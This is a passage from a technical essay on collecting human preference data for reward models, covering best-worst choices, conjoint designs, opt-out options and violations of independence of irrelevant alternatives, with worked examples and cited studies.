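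Sampling error explains some of the disagreement, and only four of the 20 numbers differed significantly between formats. But the step from severe to extreme problems accounts for 27% of the total loss from perfect to worst health in the best-worst answers, compared with 4% in the pairs, and the difference has the same direction for all five attributes. A change in scale could not cause this pattern. One possible explanation is that people notice the word "extreme" when they look for the worst item in a list.

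In the smaller comparison, by Whitty and colleagues, each of the 24 participants chose between two health technologies that differed on seven attributes, and answered profile-case questions about the seven features of a single technology. Three quarters preferred the pair questions, mostly because they liked seeing two complete options side by side. They also rated the pairs as slightly easier. Some participants found "least important" confusing because it could describe a feature that still mattered or one that was irrelevant.

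When the same question came up twice, 92% of participants repeated their answer in the pair format, compared with 42% in the best-worst format. These figures are hard to compare because someone answering at random would be consistent half of the time on a pair question but about 2% of the time on a best-worst question. A best-worst answer counted as consistent only if both choices matched, and seven features allow 42 different answers. In the best-worst format, 63% of participants repeated their choice of the most important feature and 63% repeated their choice of the least important, though they were still choosing among seven options instead of two.

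Both studies used the profile case, so neither is a good guide to how raters would judge whole responses. They suggest only that a best-worst question is not always easier than a pair. *What are colorectal cancer survivors' preferences for dietary advice?* (Wright, Gibson and colleagues, 2017) used the multi-profile case, which is much closer to reward modelling. Its 179 survey respondents, whose average age was 69, answered 12 questions with four options each, and 39% called the task easy while 2% called it very hard. They did not answer pair questions, so the survey shows that people can manage the format but not that it works better than pairs.

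### Whether worst choices mirror best ones

The sequential and maxdiff models both assume that one set of utilities explains a rater's best and worst choices, so anything that makes a response more likely to be chosen as best must make it correspondingly less likely to be chosen as worst.

Careful raters can appear to violate this, as they can with the lower places in a ranking, so a difference in scale between best and worst choices is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Suppose raters draw one preference order with Gumbel errors and report its first and last responses. If we fit one logit to the best choices and another, with reversed signs, to the worst choices, the utility gaps for four nearly equal responses will be about 44% larger in the second fit. With normal errors, the two fits agree. If large errors usually lower a response's utility rather than raise it, the gaps are larger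 for the best choices, as they were in the Dutch survey.

A difference in the relative weights is more serious. In the survey by Wright and colleagues, each option specified how, where, from whom and at what cost people would receive advice about diet after cancer treatment. They fitted the best and worst choices separately, and the two fits seemed to contradict each other. A hospital setting made an option more likely to be chosen as best, which implied that people would pay £18 for that setting, but also more likely to be chosen as worst, which implied that they would pay £152 to avoid it.

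The contradiction comes partly from how the options were constructed. Telephone calls and emails could only reach people at home, so the effect of place is hard to interpret without considering the mode of delivery. Adding the published coefficients for mode and place makes the results easier to interpret.

| Mode and place | Effect on being chosen best | Effect on being chosen worst |
|---|---|---|
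| Individual discussion in hospital | +0.68 | −1.09 |
| Telephone call at home | +0.48 | −0.63 |
| Email at home | −0.10 | +0.62 |
| Group discussion in hospital | −0.83 | +0.31 |

All four combinations now have opposite signs in the two columns, so worst choices roughly mirrored best ones, but the sizes differ. Email did better than group discussion when people chose the best option and worse when they chose the worst, although sampling error may explain some of this. Cost had only about a quarter as large an effect on the worst choices as on the best, which also explains the extreme amounts of money.

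Wright and colleagues attribute the contradictions to disagreement between respondents. They sorted respondents into three groups with similar preferences, and only one group, with 44% of the sample, valued email highly. When an option divides people in this way, many can choose it as best while many others choose it as worst. A joke in a model's response might have the same effect. If half of the raters choose the response with the joke as best and the other half as worst, its count score is 0, the same as for a dull response that nobody chooses as either. Separate counts of best and worst choices would distinguish the two responses, so they are worth keeping even if the developer trains on a combined score.

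Raters may also use different criteria to choose the best and worst responses. They may choose the worst by looking for errors, and the best by comparing the clarity of responses with no obvious errors. Accuracy would then count for more in the worst choices and clarity for more in the best, even if all raters agreed with each other.

A developer can test for this by fitting one reward score to the best choices and another to the worst, then comparing the scores on prompts outside the training data. If they differ by more than a constant factor, the developer could use the score from the worst choices to filter out bad responses and the score from the best choices to select among the rest.

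## Conjoint analysis and designed variation in responses

A rater's choice shows which response they preferred but not why. If the preferred response was more accurate, longer and more confident than the others, any of these differences could explain the choice. In conjoint analysis, researchers deal with this problem before they collect any choices, by controlling which attributes occur together.

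### From attributes to part-worths

The researcher first chooses the attributes and their levels. Suppose a developer wants to know how raters weigh a reply's correctness, length and hedging. If each attribute has two levels, such as short and long for length, there are eight possible combinations, which conjoint researchers call profiles.

The next step is the experimental design, a plan of which profiles to show and in which questions. Showing all of them quickly becomes impractical. Reynolds and colleagues give the example of seven two-level attributes, which make 128 profiles. Researchers therefore often use a fractional factorial design, a subset in which the attributes remain uncorrelated. Here four replies are enough:

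| Reply | Correct? | Length | Hedged? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Yes | Short | Yes | 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.4 |
| X | Yes | Long | No | 1.5 |
| Y | No | Short | No | 0.3 |
| Z | No | Long | Yes | −0.4 |

Across the profiles, each level of one attribute occurs once with each level of every other attribute. The developer then writes replies that fit the profiles, preferably several for each, so that the quirks of one text aren't mistaken for the effect of an attribute. Raters choose among the replies, and the developer fits a multinomial logit to their choices to estimate the part-worths.

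The utilities in the table assume fitted values of 1.5 for a correct reply, 0.3 for a short one and −0.4 for a hedged one, relative to a reply that is wrong, long and unhedged. If raters see W, X and Y together, the exponentials of the utilities are 4.06, 4.48 and 1.35, so the predicted shares are 41%, 45% and 14%. X has a slightly larger share than W because raters dislike hedging slightly more than they like brevity.

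Political scientists usually report a different quantity, the average marginal component effect. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines it as the average effect of changing one attribute's level while the other attributes keep their joint distribution. If raters compare pairs of replies with randomly drawn attributes, being correct raises a reply's chance of winning from 34.4% to 65.6%, an effect of 31 percentage points. Estimating this effect requires no assumption about the errors, but the effect changes with the number of options and the mix of other attributes, so it is harder to transfer to another format than a part-worth is.

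### Why sampled responses mix attributes up

The last layer of a reward model also computes a weighted sum of a response's features. But the network learns its own features from whatever responses a language model happened to produce, and attributes tend to occur together in those responses.

In an extreme case, every long reply is correct and every short one is wrong. If the long replies have a utility of 1.5 and the short ones 0.3, a long reply beats a short one 77% of the time. Part-worths of 1.5 for correctness and 0.3 for brevity fit this result, but so do 0 and −1.2, which would mean that raters like length and don't care about accuracy. Asking for the best of four replies, or for a full ranking, would measure the gap of 1.2 more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it is due to correctness and how much to length.

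The link is usually looser. Suppose 90% of long replies and 10% of short ones are correct, and the reward model can detect length but can't check facts. The true effect of being long is −0.30. The table shows what the model would learn from unlimited data.

| Replies shown | Fitted effect of being long |
|---|---|
| Sampled: one long and one short | +0.85 |
| Sampled: two long and two short, pick the best | +0.86 |
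| Designed: one long and one short, each correct half of the time | −0.24 |
| Designed: one long and one short, both correct or both wrong | −0.30 |

The model learns to reward length although raters prefer brevity, and larger choice sets don't correct this. Designed variation recovers the correct sign. The estimate in the third row is slightly closer to zero than −0.30 because unobserved differences in correctness act like extra noise.

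Someone could instead label each sampled reply as correct or not and include that label in the fit. Replies that break the usual pattern, such as short correct ones, would then make it possible to separate the effect of length from that of correctness. But length and correctness are correlated at 0.8 in this example, so the developer would need roughly 2.8 times as many answers as with uncorrelated attributes.

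Many studies of language models adjust for attributes in this way. *MedArena* (2026), which compares models by clinicians' preferences, adds differences in length, headers and lists to a Bradley-Terry model. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) regresses users' scores on measured attributes and finds that responses with more reasoning or nuance were more likely to get the highest score. Adjustment covers only measured attributes, and it can remove too much. If clinicians prefer a longer answer because it mentions a side effect that the shorter one omits, adjusting for length removes some of the credit for mentioning it.

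### Choosing which profiles to compare

*Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016) describes how researchers find a statistically efficient design by assuming values for the part-worths and changing the profiles until the expected standard errors are small. A design based on a single guess at these values loses efficiency quickly if the guess is wrong. A Bayesian design averages over a range of plausible values, which makes it more robust. Researchers can also update the values as answers come in, but this makes data collection more complicated.

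The information a question gives depends heavily on overlap, which means that options in the same question share a level of an attribute. If both replies are short, the rater's choice gives no direct information about length. Two replies with randomly drawn attributes match on each attribute half of the time, so pairs that differ on all three attributes give twice as much information as random pairs if the utilities are nearly equal.

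However, avoiding overlap is a poor choice when one attribute dominates. With the part-worths above, raters choose correct replies over wrong ones so often that their answers reveal little else. Pairs in which both replies are correct, or both wrong, give about 1.6 times as much information about length and hedging as pairs that differ on everything. About 430 independent answers to these matched pairs would be enough to estimate the part-worth of hedging with a standard error of 0.1. Overlap also helps with raters who always pick the correct reply when only one is correct, since they reveal their preferences about length only when both replies are correct or both are wrong.

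Efficient designs can make answers less consistent, as the pizza and holiday experiments showed. Ribeiro and colleagues looked for such effects in four datasets by checking whether any set of part-worths could predict all of a person's choices without error. This test needs no assumption about the error distribution. Their results suggest that the design can influence how people answer as well as how precise the estimates are. A small pilot with real raters is therefore a better guide to choosing a design than calculated efficiency alone.

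### Letting raters reject every response

Surveys often include an opt-out, such as "I would buy none of these". This option is attractive for reward modelling mainly because it can show whether responses are good or merely better than the others.

Suppose raters treat "none is good enough" as an option with a utility of 1, and 22% choose it when shown W, X and Y. If all three replies were worse by 1, that share would rise to 43%, but the odds of choosing one reply over another would stay the same. Without this option, choice data can't distinguish the two cases. The option can also make utilities comparable across prompts, provided that raters apply the same standard to each prompt.

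That condition may fail. Bliemer and Rose cite work by Boxall and colleagues in which people chose the current situation more often when the alternatives were similar, so a rater may opt out because the responses are too close to call. The wording of the opt-out option also matters. Kontoleon and Yabe found that people opted out more when it meant keeping their current brand than when it meant buying nothing, and that the estimates for the more important attributes changed too. Raters might likewise choose "neither is valid" and "neither is good enough to send" at quite different rates.

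Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators which of two responses was better and by how much, offering six options plus "Neither response is valid". They did not allow ties, because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. They left the "neither" answers out of the dataset, which makes sense for training on pairs but discards the only answers with information about absolute quality. An alternative from the survey literature is to ask first which response is better and then whether the better one is acceptable. The first answer can still be used as an ordinary comparison, although Bliemer and Rose warn that forced and unforced choices can lead to dramatically different results.

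### Whether ratings or choices predict better

In rating-based conjoint analysis, people give each profile a score and the researcher regresses the scores on the attribute levels. In choice-based conjoint analysis, people choose among profiles, as in the example above. Researchers often compare methods on holdout choices, which they collect from the same people but keep out of the fit. For instance, Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) used a relatively large set of holdout choices to compare ways of estimating part-worths.

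Karniouchina, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Issues in the use of ratings-based versus choice-based conjoint analysis*, found reasonably small differences between the part-worths estimated from ratings and those estimated from choices. Brand names tended to matter more in ratings and price more in choices, perhaps because options side by side are easy to compare on price. Both formats predicted choice shares about equally well when the researchers left out the option to keep shopping.

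A simulation study, *The ability of ratings and choice conjoint to predict market shares* (2002), criticises comparisons that rest on a single dataset. It recommends different formats depending on conditions such as how much consumers differ and how similar the products are. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* used a large national survey and found that models combining several kinds of task consistently predicted choices better than models based on one.

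The closest evidence from text comes from Wang and colleagues, whose annotators rated both responses before choosing between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated with preference at 0.90, but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The choices therefore reflected distinctions that the five-point scale missed. The correlation probably overstates the agreement between the formats, since someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 3 will hesitate to prefer the second.

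### Attribute ratings and learned attributes

One way to bring attributes into reward modelling is to have annotators rate them directly. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses the same attributes with responses from stronger models, and reports how the other four correlate with helpfulness.

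| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

These correlations are not part-worths, because they depend partly on how much each attribute happens to vary, which the researcher controls in a conjoint study. The correlation for coherence dropped, although nothing suggests that annotators had stopped caring about it. The newer responses averaged 3.63 out of 4 for coherence, and an attribute that hardly varies can't explain much. The correlation of 0.94 for correctness is also hard to interpret, because an annotator who likes a response may rate it highly on everything.

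*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used designed variation to train small models to detect 19 attributes, including politeness, sarcasm and values such as tradition and security. A large language model rewrote Reddit comments to show more or less of each attribute, and the small models learned from the resulting pairs. A preference model then used the small models' internal representations to predict which of two real comments had received more net votes, giving them weights that depended on the context.

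Across 45 Reddit communities, the full model was right 84.9% of the time. A version without attributes reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 percentage points. The headline 46.6% relative improvement is over OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right 57.9% of the time without training on these communities' votes.

The weights show which attributes predict votes, but people voted on ordinary comments, in which attributes still occur together. Verbosity had the most influence in a forum where people ask historians questions. Longer answers there may well contain more research, so readers could be voting for the research.

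### Experiments that vary the responses themselves

Some conjoint studies about AI ask people to compare descriptions of systems. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), for example, used a discrete choice experiment to measure how much users value different ethical principles. A description can state that a system is accurate, but a rater who reads a response has to judge whether it is accurate.

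*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) varied the length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness of actual responses, with 100 queries for each feature. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority verdict with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges.

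On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists. The language-model judges preferred flattering responses 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time. With 100 pairs per feature, the figure for people could be off by ten points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap between people and the judges.

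In the reward models' training data, when only one of two sampled responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon correlated less with human preference in the designed pairs than in the sampled data, as one would expect if jargon tends to occur in responses that are better for other reasons. The correlation for lists was higher in the designed pairs, and the correlations for length, flattery and vagueness were nearly the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two responses, so confounding may not fully explain these results.

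They then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse response had one of the features added. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. No rater had judged the extra pairs, so the researchers had assumed that each feature made a response worse, and they overcorrected where people didn't mind it. Asking raters to judge the rewritten responses would cost more but avoid this mistake.

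These experiments each changed one feature at a time, so they can't show how raters trade one feature against another. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used a full factorial design. Its 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, with a response to help them on each question. The response was either correct or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

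| Response | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Wrong | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

When answers came with only an explanation, participants scored wrong answers almost exactly as highly as correct ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, so most participants had little chance of spotting the errors. A part-worth for correctness measures how much raters reward the correctness they can detect, so it may be close to zero on hard questions even if raters value the truth highly.

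### Where the method strains with prose

Changing one attribute of a text usually changes others, whereas a survey researcher can change the price of a flight and leave everything else alone. In the factorial experiment, removing the explanation left a single sentence, so the effect of an explanation includes the effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues show a sentence on the benefits of exercise and a lengthened version that also mentions cortisol and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Anyone who preferred the longer version might have liked the extra facts rather than the length.

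Rewriting also leaves traces, such as a smoother style, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite each exaggerated response again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original. This cancels traces that both rewrites share, but not traces that appear in only one of them.

If responses vary in an unplanned attribute, Reynolds and colleagues recommend coding it and including it in the fit, which works unless it coincides perfectly with the planned one. In the factorial experiment, self-contradiction was an unplanned attribute, present in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and none of those for correct answers. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory responses and 83.3% of the consistent ones.

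Researchers can code attributes in different ways, and the choice can change the results. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) analysed 29,347 rated responses to see whether people who say that an attribute matters to them also reward it more. Averaged over seven attributes, the estimated link was 0.00 under one coding, 0.33 under another and 0.85 under a third. Using only two levels of an attribute may also be too few. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that people judged medium-length responses more accurately than short ones, but long responses brought no comparable benefit. A study that compared only short and long responses would have missed the benefit of medium length.

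Raters may ignore some attributes. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that some people seem to use only a few attributes when there are many. Survey researchers can leave attributes out of a table, but every text has a length and a tone, so a developer has to keep the less important attributes equal across responses instead. Raters may also respond to the presence of an attribute without examining it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, sources raised the ratings, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one.

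Finally, the effects of different features may not be additive. In the same experiment, an explanation raised the rating of a correct answer by 2.94 and sources raised it by 1.87. If these effects were additive, an answer with both would have been rated 7.39. The actual rating was 5.99. Some shortfall was inevitable because the scale ended at 7, a limit that choices would not have had. But participants' confidence in their own answers was also lower than the additive prediction, at 5.83 instead of 6.21.

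Fractional designs are vulnerable to this. Suppose raters don't care about length, dislike hedging in a correct reply (−0.4) and like it in a wrong one (+0.4). The utilities of W, X, Y and Z are then 1.1, 1.5, 0 and 0.4. An additive model fits these four numbers perfectly, with part-worths of 1.1 for correctness, 0 for hedging and −0.4 for brevity. The developer would wrongly conclude that raters like long replies and are indifferent to hedging, and couldn't detect the mistake from the fit. With all eight profiles, the developer could estimate the interaction between hedging and correctness.

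## Whether the other responses on screen change the choice

A reward model gives each response one number, and developers use that number whatever the response is compared with. This works only if raters' preference between two responses doesn't depend on what else they can see. The logit model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so adding a third response can't change the odds between the other two. Random utility models in general imply regularity, so adding a third response may change those odds but can't make raters more likely to choose either of the other two.

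### What would refute each assumption

Suppose raters who see only A and B split evenly between them. Other raters, picked at random, see A, B and a third response C. The table shows three possible results.

| Shares for A, B and C | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | Holds | Holds |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | Fails | Holds |
| 55%, 35%, 10% | Fails | Fails |

In the middle row, C takes all its votes from B. A logit can't reproduce this, but another random utility model can, for instance one in which everyone who ranks C first prefers B to A. In the last row, at least 5% of raters choose A only because C is there. No fixed distribution of preference orders allows that, so the result would refute random utility whatever the error distribution.

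If raters are less consistent with three responses than with two, a weak response can gain votes by accident. One that wins 5% of pair questions would get 33% if raters chose among three at random. The even split between A and B avoids this problem, because a change in consistency can't lift either of two equally good responses above 50%. The researcher should also shuffle the order, because people who pick the best answer from a list favour the earlier ones, and *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* reports that this bias is stronger in longer lists. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 800 answers from each group, at which point the expected difference is twice its standard error.

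If raters disagree with each other, their pooled answers can violate IIA even though each rater follows a logit exactly, so a violation in pooled data doesn't establish that any individual rater violates IIA. Regularity doesn't have this problem, because if every rater satisfies it, their pooled answers do too.

### Near-duplicate responses

The simplest way to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is to show two responses that mean the same thing. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" as guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should get half of the votes whether or not "feline" is shown. A logit model that gives "dog" and "cat" equal shares in a pair predicts that "dog" drops to a third when "feline" is added.

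The same mistake can reverse a reward model's ranking. Let p be the share of raters who prefer informative replies to concise ones, and let each question show three informative replies and one concise reply. Raters who want information find the three equally good and pick one at random, so each informative reply gets p/3 of the votes and the concise reply gets 1 − p. The fitted logit matches these odds:

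r(informative) − r(concise) = ln((p/3) / (1 − p)).

At p = 70%, each of the three informative replies gets 23% of the votes and the concise one gets 30%, so the fitted reward difference (informative minus concise) is −0.25. Pairwise comparisons by the same raters give ln(0.7/0.3), or +0.85. The two estimates differ by ln 3, or 1.10, at every value of p, and collecting more answers makes the multi-option estimate more precise without correcting it. Under that estimate, informative replies get the higher reward only if more than 75% of raters prefer them.

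Xu and colleagues tested this with a real reward model. They used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and sampled short replies from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They trained the model on either 800 choices between two replies or 800 choices among one GPT-3.5 reply and three GPT-4 replies. After training on pairs, it chose the preferred reply in about 70% of test pairs. After training on sets of four, it did so in fewer than 50% and tended to score the GPT-3.5 replies higher.

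The replies were real, but no person judged them. GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions to want a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it picked a GPT-4 reply about 70% of the time in both formats. The experiment therefore shows what ordinary training does with choices of this kind, and leaves open whether human raters make such choices. (The paper's own illustration of IIA also contains a slip. If a rater picks the concise reply 40% of the time in a pair, IIA implies 18% beside three informative replies, and not the two thirds that Xu and colleagues state.)

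A fixed ratio of three to one may look contrived, but sampling from a language model can produce something similar. Xu and colleagues analyse a model that writes the more popular kind of response with probability ζ and fills each set of k responses with independent samples. The popular kind gets the lower reward if the share of raters who prefer it is below

(ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

With ζ = 0.8 and sets of four, the threshold is 66%. A language model that already writes what most people want therefore makes it harder for the reward model to learn this preference. In simulations where 60% of raters preferred the popular kind of response, tuning on pairs produced language models that consistently wrote that kind, while tuning on larger sets produced models that consistently wrote the other kind.

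Samples from real language models tend to resemble each other. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 models, then used another model to classify each response's values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that stressed economic and physical security. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably add variety. Yet when 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses written to differ in these values, their preferences fell on both sides. Responses with the same values can still differ in accuracy or clarity, so these figures don't measure near-duplication directly, but they suggest that choice sets with three similar responses and one outlier are common.

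### Why pair questions mostly hide the problem

When the two responses in a pair question are of different kinds, the kind the majority prefers wins more often, because there is no third response to split the vote. A choice between two responses of the same kind does not show which kind is better. With k = 2, the formula above gives a threshold of 50% for every value of ζ.

This protection is complete when there are only two kinds of response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that with three or more, near-duplicates can affect even a model fitted to pairwise comparisons. When raters compare every pair equally often, the usual fitting method ranks responses by their average win rate against all others, so adding a copy of one response gives extra weight to comparisons against that response.

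In the cycle from the first section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so all three get the same reward. If a copy of B is added, A beats both copies and C loses to both. A's average win rate rises to 56% and C's falls to 44%. A Bradley-Terry fit then puts A ahead of C by 0.34, although no rater has changed their mind and C still beats A in two thirds of direct comparisons.

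Voting theorists call the property that fails here independence of clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points out that some standard RLHF methods implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many rivals it beats and badly violates this property. Procaccia and colleagues also demonstrate the effect with descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions focused on romance got the highest average reward in the original data, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions focused on art did. They built the example to show the problem and say that it doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs.

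Some training methods fail on pairwise comparisons even when there are only two kinds of response. Inclusive learning, for example, uses the language model's log probability of a response as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 phrasings to an idea with 100. The method gives each phrasing of the more popular idea 1.5 times the probability of each phrasing of the less popular one. Since the less popular idea has ten times as many phrasings, the tuned model expresses the more popular one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, because long messages can be phrased in more ways than short ones.

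### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Psychologists have documented three ways that adding an option changes the choice between two existing ones. Suppose A is a thorough reply and B is a brief one.

| Effect | The added reply C | Typical result | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Much like B, and about as good | C takes votes mainly from B | Fails | Holds |
| Compromise | Even longer and more thorough than A | A, now in the middle, gains on B | Fails | Fails only if A's own share rises |
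| Attraction | Like A but clearly worse | A gains on B | Fails | Fails only if A's own share rises |

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* explains that the effects matter to theorists because they rule out every model in which each option has a single value and its chance of being chosen rises with that value and falls with its rivals' values. This class includes reward models with Gumbel errors and those with independent normal errors of equal variance. Suppose 55% of people prefer cats to dogs. "Cat" then beats "dog" in a pair, but if "feline" is added and the cat lovers split evenly between the two synonyms, "dog" gets 45% of the votes and "cat" gets 27.5%. No model with independent, identically distributed errors can produce this reversal.

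*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) measured the similarity effect in people, using paths around an obstacle on a grid rather than text. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. In another group of 37 people, who had one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% went left. A logit fitted to the first group predicts 23%, which is inconsistent with the data. If people treat the three right-hand paths as one option, the prediction is 47.5%, which fits, though with 37 people the true share could still be some way below that.

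*Deviations of rational choice* describes a camera experiment by Tversky and Simonson on the compromise effect. People offered a cheap camera or a mid-priced one split about evenly. When others were also offered an expensive camera, about a quarter chose the cheap one, half the mid-priced one and a quarter the expensive one. The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one rose from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. The mid-priced camera's share stayed at a half, so regularity held, but a random utility model can fit these shares only if about a quarter of people rank the expensive camera first, the cheap one second and the mid-priced one last. Few shoppers seem likely to prefer both extremes to the middle, so the result counts against random utility even though it doesn't strictly refute it.

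The attraction effect is the most direct threat to regularity, but it doesn't appear in every setup. In an experiment on gambles, *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* found that clearly worse decoys changed people's choices even though people picked those decoys in only 2% of trials. Compromise decoys had a weaker influence. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites human studies in which the attraction effect became negligible or even reversed when the decoy's position relative to the other options changed. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also describes an effect called repulsion, in which a nearby option that is clearly better can make people less likely to choose the target.

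Some of the variation may come from how the effects are measured. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, find pitfalls in a common measure and propose more robust tests. Many experiments also compare two different sets of three options without ever showing the original pair alone, so they can refute IIA but cannot test regularity.

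There are reasons to expect a weaker attraction effect with text. In experiments on gambles, people can easily see that one option offers a lower prize at the same odds, whereas a rater has to read two long replies closely to see that one is a worse version of the other. In a simulation in *A unifying Bayesian account of contextual effects in value-based choice*, both the attraction and the similarity effect disappeared when the chooser was very uncertain about the options' rewards. This is one model's prediction and needs to be tested with readers.

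### What happens when the options are text

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested this by asking crowd workers to rank three documents by relevance to a topic. The documents came from web pages, news stories and medical articles. Document A was relevant and B was not. The third was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, which was also irrelevant but resembled neither A nor B. Workers ranked B first 35% of the time when the third document was C and 12% of the time when it was D.

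This is strong evidence against IIA. A came first most often in both conditions, so B's odds against A were at most 0.27 when D was also shown and at least 0.54 when C was. Noisier answers would also bring the odds closer to even, and two similar documents may have made the task harder.

The result may violate regularity, but this is uncertain because no worker saw A and B alone. Regularity requires B to win at least 35% of comparisons with only A and B. When workers labelled single documents as relevant or irrelevant, they were right about 80% of the time. If they judged A and B separately at that rate and guessed when both got the same label, B would win 20% of comparisons. This rough estimate is below 35%, which suggests a violation, but a direct comparison might give a different figure.

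The explanation may be that workers who see two documents on the same subject infer that the topic is about that subject, and may have little to do with one document making another look good. Raters could make the same inference from model responses. If two of three replies give the same wrong date, a rater who doesn't know the date may take the agreement as evidence. Each near-duplicate would then make the other more likely to be chosen, instead of splitting the vote as "cat" and "feline" did. This is more likely when raters are trying to work out what is true, while vote splitting is more likely when they know what they like.

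Language models that act as labellers also show context effects. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, models chose among job candidates. The attraction effect varied with the decoy's position, and GPT-4 showed strong signs of a compromise effect, while GPT-3.5 showed it less. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Adding a third investment that was worse in both respects could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, though the order of preference was fairly stable. These violations occurred because the scores changed when the third option appeared in the prompt. They can't come from the wrong error distribution, since a language model picks its next word by exactly the logit formula.

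### Choice models that allow for similar responses

A nested logit puts similar responses into groups and lets the responses within a group share part of their error. A parameter λ runs from 1, where the errors are independent and the model is an ordinary logit, down towards 0, where the group behaves like a single option. For three equally good informative replies and one concise reply, the fitted difference becomes

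r(informative) − r(concise) = ln(p / (1 − p)) − λ ln 3.

At p = 70% the difference is −0.25 with λ = 1, +0.30 with λ = 0.5, and close to +0.85 as λ approaches 0. The developer has to decide which responses belong together and estimate λ from the answers. If every question shows three informative replies and one concise one, the developer can't separate λ from the reward difference. The mix has to vary between questions, which is easy to do by adding some pair questions.

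A mixed logit averages the logit's choice probabilities over different types of rater. Suppose 70% of raters assign informative replies a utility 3 higher than concise ones, and the rest prefer concise replies by the same amount. When one concise reply is shown with three informative replies instead of one, the informative replies' combined share of choices rises from 68% to 73%, whereas an ordinary logit fitted to the pairs predicts 86%. A mixed logit gives a separate set of utilities for each type, so the developer must still decide how to turn them into one reward. The developer also needs data that can distinguish the types, such as many answers from each rater.

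A probit with correlated normal errors can account for similar responses without groups or types. If A and B are equally good and the developer adds a near-copy of A, B's share is 33% when the copies have independent errors, 43% when their errors correlate at 0.8, and 50% when the errors are identical. But the model needs a correlation for every pair of responses, and since most responses appear in only one question, the developer would have to predict the correlations from the text. Computing the choice probabilities also requires the same difficult integrals as the rank-ordered probit. Tang and Feng list the probit and the nested logit among the models that could be used to train a language model, but their experiments use only the multinomial logit and a model based on distances between rankings.

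Bobu and colleagues propose a cheaper rule, called LESS, which divides each option's logit weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(i) ∝ exp(V(i)) / Σ s(i, j),

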